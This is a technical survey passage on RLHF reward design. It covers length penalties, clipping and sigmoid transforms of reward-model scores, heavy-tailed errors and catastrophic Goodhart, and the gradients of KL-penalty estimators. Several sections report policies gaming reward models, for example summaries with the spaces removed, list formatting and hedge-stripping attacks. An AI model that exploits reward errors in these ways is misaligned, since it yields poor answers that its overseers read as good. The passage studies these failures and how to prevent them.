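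The two have very different theoretical standing. The soft penalty is a fixed function of the response, so training still has a well-defined objective, though not the original one. The penalty is also small enough that length never outweighs correctness, since a correct answer at the limit earns 0 and a short wrong one earns −1.

Filtering a truncated response out of the gradient has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline. The baseline moves as the policy improves, so filtering does not correspond to any fixed reward. For example, if a group of four responses to one problem has one right answer (reward 1), two wrong answers and one truncated response (−1 each), the mean reward is −0.5. Before any rescaling, the right answer has an advantage of 1.5 and each of the others has −0.5. Filtering changes the truncated response's advantage to 0. On a problem that the model will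 probably get wrong, running out of space is then penalised less than finishing with a wrong answer.

The pseudonymous blogger kalomaze makes a related objection in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*. People who use the finished model do not filter out its overlong answers, so a training set without them differs systematically from real use and applies no direct pressure against them. An unfinished answer should be scored as a failure if the deployed model will face the same length limit, but if the limit only reflects the memory available during training, penalising answers that reach it teaches the model a restriction that is not part of the task.

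*DAPO* reports accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Adding overlong filtering raised this to 36%, then a wider clipping range raised it to 38% and the soft penalty to 41%. Two further changes brought the final system to 50%. Each gain depends on the changes already in place, so the soft penalty's three-point gain is weak evidence of its effect on plain GRPO.

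The running total also includes overlong filtering, but verl's *Recipe* for reproducing the system states that most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without it because it overlaps with the soft penalty. The recipe leaves it out for that reason. The six points that filtering added to plain GRPO are still evidence that truncated responses matter in this setting.

There is still no standard practice. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* offers both methods and combines them in a suggested configuration based on DAPO. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a soft penalty with an adjustable slope and a floor that keeps the reward above zero. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce extremely long outputs, adopts three other parts of DAPO but does not list the length penalty among them. All of these choices are for reasoning tasks with checked answers,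 where a response may need thousands of tokens to reach its result. They do not carry over directly to RLHF, because human comparisons can already reflect a preference about length, and a separate penalty may count that preference twice.

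## Clipping and squashing reward-model scores

Raw reward-model scores break the assumption that rewards are bounded, because the model's final linear layer can output any number. On validation data, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward models of Huang and colleagues gave scores from about −3.0 to 11.8, with a mean of 4.8. That range is modest, but at their $\beta$ of 0.05, the exponential factor in the optimal policy is more than $10^{60}$ times as large for a response with the top score as for one with the mean score. Training can also produce responses that score higher than any in the validation data.

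Passing every score through a bounded function before training makes the assumption true. It also changes the objective.

### How the transforms change the best policy

Hard clipping replaces any score outside a fixed range with the nearer limit. (PPO's clipping is different and acts on probability ratios.) The sigmoid and log-sigmoid transforms use the difference $z = r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ between a response's score and the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The reference answer usually comes from the reference policy. The sigmoid transform uses $\sigma(z)$ as the reward, and the log-sigmoid transform uses $\log \sigma(z)$.

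| Lead $z$ | Clipped to [−3, 3] | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3 | 0.007 | −5.007 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |

Substituting each transform into the closed form gives its best policy:

$$\pi^*_{\text{clip}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\text{clip}(z)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*_{\text{sig}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sigma(z)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*_{\text{log-sig}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \sigma(z)^{1/\beta}$$

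With hard clipping, all responses above the upper limit earn the same reward, so the best policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(z)$ is the probability that a person prefers the response to the reference answer, so the average sigmoid reward is a predicted win rate. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) derives the log-sigmoid reward from Bayes' rule. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy for this reward is the reference policy conditioned on the response beating the reference answer.

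Their example compares two very good responses, which beat the reference answer with probability 0.99 and 0.999. Relative to the reference policy, at $\beta = 1$ the raw score multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model probably cannot reliably distinguish two such responses, so the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise. At $\beta = 0.05$, the raw factor is about $10^{20}$, while the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid both give about 1.2.

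The sigmoid separates bad responses much less than the log-sigmoid does. If two responses beat the reference answer with probability 0.01 and 0.001, then at $\beta = 1$ the log-sigmoid gives the first 10 times the weight of the second, while the sigmoid gives it only 1.01 times the weight. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so it doesn't strictly satisfy the boundedness assumption, but its upper bound keeps the exponential in the closed form finite.

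All these transforms change the trade-off between reward and KL by an amount that depends on the score. For two responses with similar scores, a transform multiplies the gap between the scores by its slope, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that slope. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at $z = 0$ and 0.0066 at $z = 5$, so a $\beta$ of 0.05 acts like 0.2 for scores near the reference answer's and like 7.5 for scores five points higher.

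The sigmoid and log-sigmoid preserve the ranking of single responses, and clipping only adds ties. But all three can reverse the ranking of policies by average reward. Suppose policy A always scores 2 points above the reference answer, while policy B scores 6 points above it half the time and 1 point below it the other half. B has the higher average raw score, 2.5 against 2. With the sigmoid, A averages 0.88 and B 0.63. Clipping to [−3, 3] and the log-sigmoid also put A first. If the goal is to beat the reference answer as often as possible, the sigmoid's ranking is the correct one.

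Squashing also makes the zero point matter, because each prompt's undetermined constant no longer cancels when scores pass through a nonlinear function. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt removes the constant. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference score of 0 instead gave worse results than training on raw scores. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the theory.

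### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

The main theoretical argument for bounding reward-model scores concerns rare, extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is the error. They ask whether a KL penalty can keep a policy from exploiting $X$.

The answer depends on how fast the probability of an extreme score falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive $a$, $P(U > t)$ exceeds $e^{-at}$ for all large enough $t$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

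For a heavy-tailed score, the proof constructs a policy as follows. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the share of responses scoring above it to $c/t$, without changing relative probabilities on either side of the threshold. A share of $c/t$ now scores at least $t$, so the average score rises by roughly $c$ or more. The cost is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}$$

With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$ and cancels the $t$ in the denominator, so the KL divergence approaches a constant. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The table shows both cases for $c = 10$, a gain of about 10 points or more.

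| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above $t$ | KL if $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$ | KL if $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

Since $c$ can be any number, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. $Z(x)$ in the closed form is infinite, so the objective has no maximum for any $\beta$.

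The argument works only if the score is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the reference policy must have nearly the same average quality. The score can then grow without limit while quality does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument does not require the score's errors to be independent of quality.

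The result changes if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the score has a continuous distribution. Lowering $\beta$ then makes the average quality of the best policy grow without limit. This can fail if error and quality are not independent. In one example from the paper, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Almost all extremely high scores then come from responses in that range, so selecting for high scores cannot raise average quality much above 1.

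A bound blocks the heavy-tailed route because no response can score high enough to compensate for being rare. If rewards lie between $a$ and $b$, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le (b-a)\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})/2}$$

At the KL of 0.002 in the table's last row, the average sigmoid reward can rise by no more than about 0.03. This limit requires the code to squash each score before averaging. If the code squashes the average score instead, a few extreme responses can still push the result close to the sigmoid's maximum with almost no increase in KL.

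Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Outputting the best one they found 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out more exploitable ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and uses artificially created heavy tails in one of its experiments.

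Zhang and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. The optimal policy is then generally proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(r-t)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, where $t$ is a threshold and responses scoring below it get zero probability. A power of the reward replaces the exponential that KL produces, so extreme scores have much less influence. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that a fixed limit on the divergence keeps the average reward finite. In their experiments, this penalty also kept the reward model's scores closer to a separate measure of quality than KL did.

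### Errors that survive a bound

An increasing transform, such as a squashing function, cannot correct a reward model that ranks a bad response above a good one. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and one that exploits weaknesses in reward models. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. On one type of attack, which the paper calls hedge stripping, one model did so in only 21% of pairs.

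Even a bounded reward error can make a bad answer the most likely one when $\beta$ is low. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy gives the worst answer 2% of the time and each of the others 49%. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score, which gives the worst answer the highest reward. If spurious scores lie between 0 and 1, the worst answer's reward can exceed the best answer's by at most 0.1. With that difference, the worst answer becomes more likely than the best once $\beta$ falls below 0.031. At $\beta = 0.005$, it is about 20 million times more likely.

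Bounding the reward can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose returns really are heavy-tailed. Clipping would give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward, so the system would have no incentive to distinguish them.

### Over-optimization without heavy tails

In two of Huang and colleagues' PPO summarization runs with one-billion-parameter models, the policy achieved higher values of the RLHF objective while its summaries got worse. The runs reached a KL of about 50 and 85, and the objective was higher even after subtracting the resulting penalties of about 2.5 and 4.25 points at $\beta = 0.05$. A GPT judge preferred the summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces, as in "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated".

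The optimizer worked as intended in these runs, so the problem was the reward or the penalty weight. The one-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, which is below chance, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. Ordinary ranking errors may therefore explain the failure without any heavy tail.

A sigmoid reward would have ruled out these policies. It can rise by at most 1, and the penalty subtracts 0.05 per unit of KL, so any policy with a KL above 20 has a lower objective value than the reference policy. But a larger $\beta$ with the raw score could also have ruled them out, and neither change would have improved the reward model's ranking. Huang and colleagues did not test squashing on these runs.

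### Early ablations of scaling, clipping and the KL weight

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) describes "pattern collapse" in a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model trained with PPO. The reward kept rising and the loss looked healthy, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. Responses also grew longer and more predictable. After the collapse, the trained policy's reward scores had a long tail, whereas the theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns scores under the reference policy.

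Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation did not prevent the collapse. Normalizing and then clipping rewards helped for a time. With a limit of 0.3 standard deviations, about three quarters of normally distributed scores would be clipped, so the reward would mostly indicate whether a response was above or below average. Even with clipping, the warning signs kept rising slowly, and Zheng and colleagues expected a collapse in longer training. Looser limits led to higher rewards later, but the higher rewards did not mean better responses.

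A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 worked better and allowed longer training. Lower weights led to higher rewards and more drift. Anthropic had earlier used a weight of 0.001 and found no significant effect, possibly because the weight was so small. Zheng and colleagues' final recipe normalizes and clips rewards using past means and variances, then adds the KL penalty. Training with it remained stable for 10,000 steps. They advise against using every kind of clipping at once, because clipping advantages and clipping the value network's loss interfered with each other.

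These ablations mostly compare training curves on a subset of the data, and the paper's stated priority was stability over final quality. They are good evidence that a KL penalty and some limit on rewards can delay collapse in one setup, but they don't show which transform is best.

### Tests of the sigmoid and log-sigmoid

A fair test of a transform has to separate the effect of its shape from its effect on the KL trade-off, so Wang and colleagues trained policies with many KL weights and compared them at similar KL. They used PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than the raw score at every KL level, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. It also reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The PaLM 2 judge's agreement is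 important because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and may share some of their errors.

The log-sigmoid also helps when training combines several rewards. Suppose one response beats its reference answers on helpfulness and harmlessness with probability 0.9 each, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum. The sum of log-sigmoids favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at $\beta = 1$, because it is the log-probability of beating the reference answers on both goals, assuming independent judgements. In training on both goals, this sum also outperformed weighted sums of raw scores.

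*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares more transforms in a single PPO setup, with a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a KL weight of 0.005. After one epoch, DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's responses against those of the fine-tuned starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and the starting model's average response length was 899.

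| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled to [0, 1] by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed completely, even though a clipped reward is bounded at any given moment. This is probably because the limits depend on a running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores. Fu and colleagues did reduce over-optimization when they used a fixed ceiling, such as 5 points, which the policy cannot raise.

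The KL weight may account for part of the other differences, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores also improved the win rate. Rescaling scores that span 20 points to the range from 0 to 1 turns a weight of 0.005 into an effective 0.1, and the sigmoid multiplies the effective weight by at least 4. The table compares methods at the same nominal weight, so it does not show whether the sigmoid would beat a well-tuned penalty on raw scores. The sigmoid's shape does seem to help in longer training, since over a second epoch the win rate held steady with the sigmoid but fell with min-max rescaling.

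Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the value network, which predicts very large returns poorly. Their theorem bounds the variance of returns by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, but at their $\gamma$ of 0.999 that bound is a million. A simpler and more informative bound is that a single score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

They later compared the sigmoid with raw scores on four base models, using a dialogue dataset and GPT-5 nano as the judge. With PPO, raw scores led to collapse on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which the sigmoid prevented. On Qwen3 4B, neither collapsed and the sigmoid had no clear advantage. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no value network. On Llama, the GRPO win rate with raw scores fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, while the sigmoid run ended near 0.62. On Qwen, raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 0.84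 against 0.81. GRPO may also undo some of the squashing, because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the small gaps between saturated scores.

The sigmoid levels off too late to avoid all unreliable scores. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted win probability tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, and became less reliable above that. A policy can still gain up to 0.2 points by pushing the prediction from 0.8 toward 1, and at $\beta = 0.005$ a gain of 0.2 corresponds to a factor of $e^{40}$ in relative probability. The transform also barely improved the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main practical benefit was keeping runs near their peak for longer, which made the choice of when to stop less critical.

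## Computing the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

In the runs described above, whether training stayed stable often depended on the weight of the KL penalty. That weight has its intended meaning only if the penalty in the code has the gradient that the theory assumes. The exact reverse KL is a sum over every possible response, so code estimates it from responses the policy has just sampled. The programmer has to choose a formula for the estimate and whether to put it in the reward or in the loss.

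PPO-based RLHF puts the KL estimate in the reward, and GRPO puts it in the loss. These placements give different gradients even when the formula for the estimate is the same. Some combinations of formula and placement cancel or reverse the penalty.

### Three estimates of the same quantity

In a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), the first author of the PPO paper compared three estimators that now go by the names k1, k2 and k3. For a response $y$ sampled from the policy, let $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) / \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Then

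$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

k1 is unbiased because its average is the reverse KL by definition. It is also noisy, because large positive and negative terms have to cancel to give the true value. A KL divergence is never negative, but k1 is negative for every response that the policy has made less likely. k2 is never negative and varies less, but it has some bias. k3 adds $w - 1$ to k1. Under the policy's own samples, $w$ averages $\sum_y \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = 1$, so k3 has the same mean as k1. k3 is also never negative, because $\log w \le w - 1$.

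Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with unit variance. With means 0.1 apart, the true KL is 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times that value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was 0.2%. With means 1 apart, the true KL is 0.5. The standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times that value, and the bias of k2 rose to 25%. On these figures, k3 looks like the best choice for estimating the value of a KL divergence, for instance to monitor a run, which is the subject of the post. However, an estimator that gives a good estimate of the value can have a bad gradient.

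The two-answer example shows how the estimators behave on single samples. The policy gives the better answer with probability 0.731 and the reference policy gives it with probability 0.5, so the true reverse KL is 0.111.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer sampled | 0.380 | 0.072 | 0.064 |
| Worse answer sampled | −0.620 | 0.192 | 0.239 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 0.111 | 0.104 | 0.111 |

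### What automatic differentiation leaves out

The weights $\theta$ affect the average of an estimate $k(y)$ in two ways. They change the value of $k$ for a given response, and they change how often the policy produces that response. The product rule separates the two:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, k(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big]}_{\text{value part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[k(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{sampling part}}$$

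Automatic differentiation produces only the value part of the gradient when the KL estimate is in the loss, because the batch is by then a fixed list of responses, with no record of how the weights influenced which ones were sampled. If the estimate is in the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number that multiplies $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which produces only the sampling part. Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the consequences for all three estimators in the loss in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

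For k1, the value part is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero by the baseline argument, so the sampling part is the whole gradient. Putting k1 in the reward is therefore correct, while putting it in the loss only adds noise and applies no penalty at any $\beta$.

The derivative of k2 is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and its average is exactly the gradient of the reverse KL. Using k2 in the loss therefore gives an unbiased gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimator of the KL itself.

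For k3, the derivative is $(1 - w)\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. The 1 averages to zero, and the $w$ turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(1-w)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO's penalty has the value of one divergence and the gradient of the other.

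Since k3 is unbiased, its two parts must add up to the gradient of the reverse KL. So k3 in the reward contributes the gradient of the reverse KL minus the gradient of the forward KL. The table gives the average gradient of each penalty in the two-answer example, where a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of the better answer to $\sigma(\theta) = 0.731$. The correct value is 0.197. A positive value means the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference probability of 0.5.

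| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.197 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.024 | 0.197 |
| k3 | −0.034 | 0.231 |

The negative entries push the policy away from the reference. k3 is 0.239 for the worse answer and 0.064 for the better one, because the policy has changed the worse answer's probability by a larger factor. Subtracting these penalties from the reward makes the worse answer even less likely. In this example, the gradient from putting k3 in the reward has the wrong sign at every probability except 0.5, where it is zero.

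Tang and Munos use a small variation to show that k3 in the loss regularizes somewhat by accident. The estimator $-\log w + \lambda(w - 1)$ is unbiased for any number $\lambda$, which serves only to reduce noise. But its gradient in the loss is $\lambda$ times the gradient of the forward KL. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore doubles the penalty, even though it shouldn't affect the estimator's average, and setting $\lambda$ to zero recovers k1 and removes the penalty. They call the usual implementation a bug.

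### The best policy under a forward-KL penalty

A forward-KL penalty changes the objective to $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi)$. Its maximum follows from setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ equal to a multiplier $\lambda$ (unrelated to the coefficient above), which keeps the probabilities summing to 1:

$$r(y) + \beta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

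For two equally likely answers with rewards 1 and 0, the better answer's probability $p$ solves $p^2 + (\beta - 1)p - \beta/2 = 0$. At $\beta = 1$ this gives $p = \sqrt{0.5}$.

| $\beta$ | Better answer, reverse-KL penalty | Better answer, forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52498 | 0.52494 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.9525 |

With a strong penalty, the two policies are almost the same because, as Schulman explains, both divergences reduce to the same quadratic function close to the reference. With a weak penalty, the policies differ. At $\beta = 0.1$, the worse answer is about a thousand times as probable under the forward KL as under the reverse KL, because a low reward reduces an answer's probability through a reciprocal rather than an exponential.

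The forward KL is therefore the more conservative penalty only for responses that the reference policy already gives. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy makes up half of the optimal policy's output if its reward is 0.2 points higher than that of the others, compared with 1.38 points under the reverse KL. The forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses, which almost never include this one, so raising its probability increases the penalty almost entirely by lowering the probability of the others. If the high reward is a reward model error, k3 in the loss is in theory a much weaker defence than the penalty it replaces.

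### How one token affects the penalty on later ones

So far a response has been a single choice. Language models choose token by token, and code computes k1, k2 or k3 at each token. Writing $\delta_s$ for the policy's log-probability of token $s$ minus the reference policy's, the gradient of the reverse KL for the whole response is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s \ge t} \delta_s\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

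In the gradient of the sequence-level KL, the gradient of each token $t$'s log-probability is multiplied by the sum of the log-ratios at positions $s \ge t$, because the token affects which later tokens the policy samples. A loss computed separately at each token keeps only the $s = t$ term, even if it uses k2.

Suppose a response opens with token A or B, and the policy and the reference policy both choose each half of the time. Their continuations are identical after A but have a KL of 2 after B. A token-level loss gives the opening token no gradient because the two policies assign it the same probabilities. But the KL for the whole response is 1, and the policy could lower it by opening with A more often. If the continuations stay fixed, this KL is lowest when the policy chooses A 88.1% of the time.

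PPO-based RLHF gets this right by default because it subtracts k1 from the reward at each token, so the return from a token includes the penalties on all later ones. With k3 in the loss, the missing terms make the average gradient a sum of forward-KL gradients at single tokens, with the preceding tokens sampled from the current policy. This is not even the gradient of the forward KL for whole responses, which would require sampling the preceding tokens from the reference policy.

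Applying k3 to whole responses instead creates a numerical problem. The formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the probabilities of entire outputs in the ratio $w$. If each of 100 tokens is 10% less likely under the policy than under the reference policy, $w$ is about 37,600, while k1 is −10.5 and k2 is 55.5. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, ran into this problem with diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes and have no natural token-by-token probabilities. They put each estimator in the loss at the level of the whole response and trained on Sudoku puzzles. Training fluctuated and collapsed with k1, stalled at a low reward with k3, and improved steadily to the highest reward with k2. That ordering matches the theory, although their probabilities were approximations.

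### Clamping the penalty and adjusting its weight

Values of k1 can be negative, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that even the estimate from a whole batch can be. Because negative values look like a mistake, some code replaces them with zero before subtracting the penalty from the reward. This weakens the penalty's effect on training, even though it raises the average penalty from 0.111 to 0.278 in the two-answer example at 0.731.

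With the unclamped penalty at $\beta = 1$, the worse answer gets a bonus of 0.620 for having become rarer than under the reference policy. Both answers then have the same net reward, 0.620, and the policy stops changing. Clamping removes the bonus. The better answer still gets $1 - 0.380 = 0.620$ but the worse one gets 0, so the policy keeps shifting toward the better answer. Even when the policy always gives the better answer, that answer's net reward is $1 - \log 2 = 0.307$, which is still above 0, so the clamped penalty has no balance point short of certainty at this $\beta$. At $\beta = 2$, it balances when the better answer has probability 0.824, compared with 0.622 under the correct penalty. Clamping at zero therefore changes the objective and weakens the restraint on the policy while raising the logged KL. An implementation that needs a non-negative number for its logs can compute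 k3 there and leave k1 in the reward.

Another common addition adjusts $\beta$ during training. OpenAI's 2019 experiments with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* set a target for the KL and corrected $\beta$ after each batch:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\, e), \qquad e = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{measured}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1, \text{ limited to } [-0.2,\, 0.2]$$

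If the measured KL is twice the target, $\beta$ rises by 2%. Training has no fixed objective while $\beta$ moves. If $\beta$ settles, the result is the best policy for the final $\beta$, which is also the policy with the highest reward at the target KL. The scale of the reward then doesn't affect the final policy. With a target of 0.111 in the two-answer example, $\beta$ settles at 1 and the policy at 0.731. If both rewards double, $\beta$ settles at 2 with the same policy. Normalizing reward scores therefore doesn't change where training ends, as it would with a fixed $\beta$. However, someone has to choose the target, and a noisy or clamped KL measurement shifts $\beta$.

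Resetting the reference policy during training is, in theory, equivalent to lowering $\beta$. If each round reaches the optimal policy and the next round uses that policy as its reference, the exponential factors multiply. After $k$ rounds the policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{k r/\beta}$ up to normalization, which is also the optimum for a single run with $\beta/k$. In RLHF experiments, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the two methods reached matching reward model scores, as predicted, but that resets gave significantly higher true reward than a lower $\beta$. The theoretical optimum alone therefore does not determine how much a finite run exploits the reward model.

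### Which combinations train stably

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) test placement most directly in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, using an automatic answer checker instead of a reward model. They tested k1 and k3 each in the reward and in the loss, with $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used each batch for a single on-policy update and computed the advantage as a response's reward minus the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation.

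| Penalty | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of $\beta$ |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus a forward-KL term | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1; the paper's text and caption disagree about 0.1. When training was stable, Qwen scored about as well as with no penalty, as expected from a term that averages to zero. Shah and colleagues attribute the unstable runs to the noise this term adds, and the collapse with k3 in the reward to bias and variance. The wrong sign in the two-answer example suggests a more specific mechanism for the collapse, which they did not test.

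They then compared the two stable configurations on mathematics problems and, as out-of-domain tasks, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. k1 in the reward did better throughout. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6.21% in-domain and 19.06% out-of-domain. For Llama, the gain was larger in-domain (15.94%) than out-of-domain (3.65%).

Another run put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores both parts of the gradient. At $\beta = 0.1$ on Qwen, this version and two correct versions of k1 all beat k3 in the loss alone. Because both k3 versions use the same estimator, comparing them helps to separate the bias caused by the missing part of the gradient from noise.

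Some of the gap may still come from the strength of the penalty. Raising $\beta$ lowered scores in both stable configurations, and the same $\beta$ can restrain the policy by different amounts when the divergences differ. The forward KL from the reference policy stayed lower with k3 in the loss, which is consistent with a stronger restraint, but Shah and colleagues caution that their measurements do not explain the difference in performance. A comparison at equal KL would test this better.

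Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with checked answers and plotted reward against the reverse KL. At $\beta = 0.001$, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the forward and reverse KL to agree. k1 in the loss had the highest KL at a given reward whatever its $\beta$, as expected of a penalty that has no effect.

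To see what happens when the policy is further from the reference, they started an 8-billion-parameter model far from a 70-billion-parameter one and trained it only to reduce the KL between them. Using k3 in the loss made little progress on the reverse KL, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. Including the effect on later tokens sped this up, and variance reduction sped it up again. This was distillation with no reward, so it isolates the effect of the penalty. However, the models started further apart than a strongly penalized RLHF run would ever move a policy from its reference.

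### Why a biased penalty can still be stable

Stability across the four configurations tracks the direction of the average KL gradient more closely than its bias. k3 in the loss trains well even though its gradient is biased and leads to a different optimal policy. Its average gradient is that of the forward KL, which, like the reverse KL, has its minimum at the reference policy, so it still pulls the policy back. The two configurations that failed lack this pull. The gradient of k1 in the loss averages to zero, and k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference.

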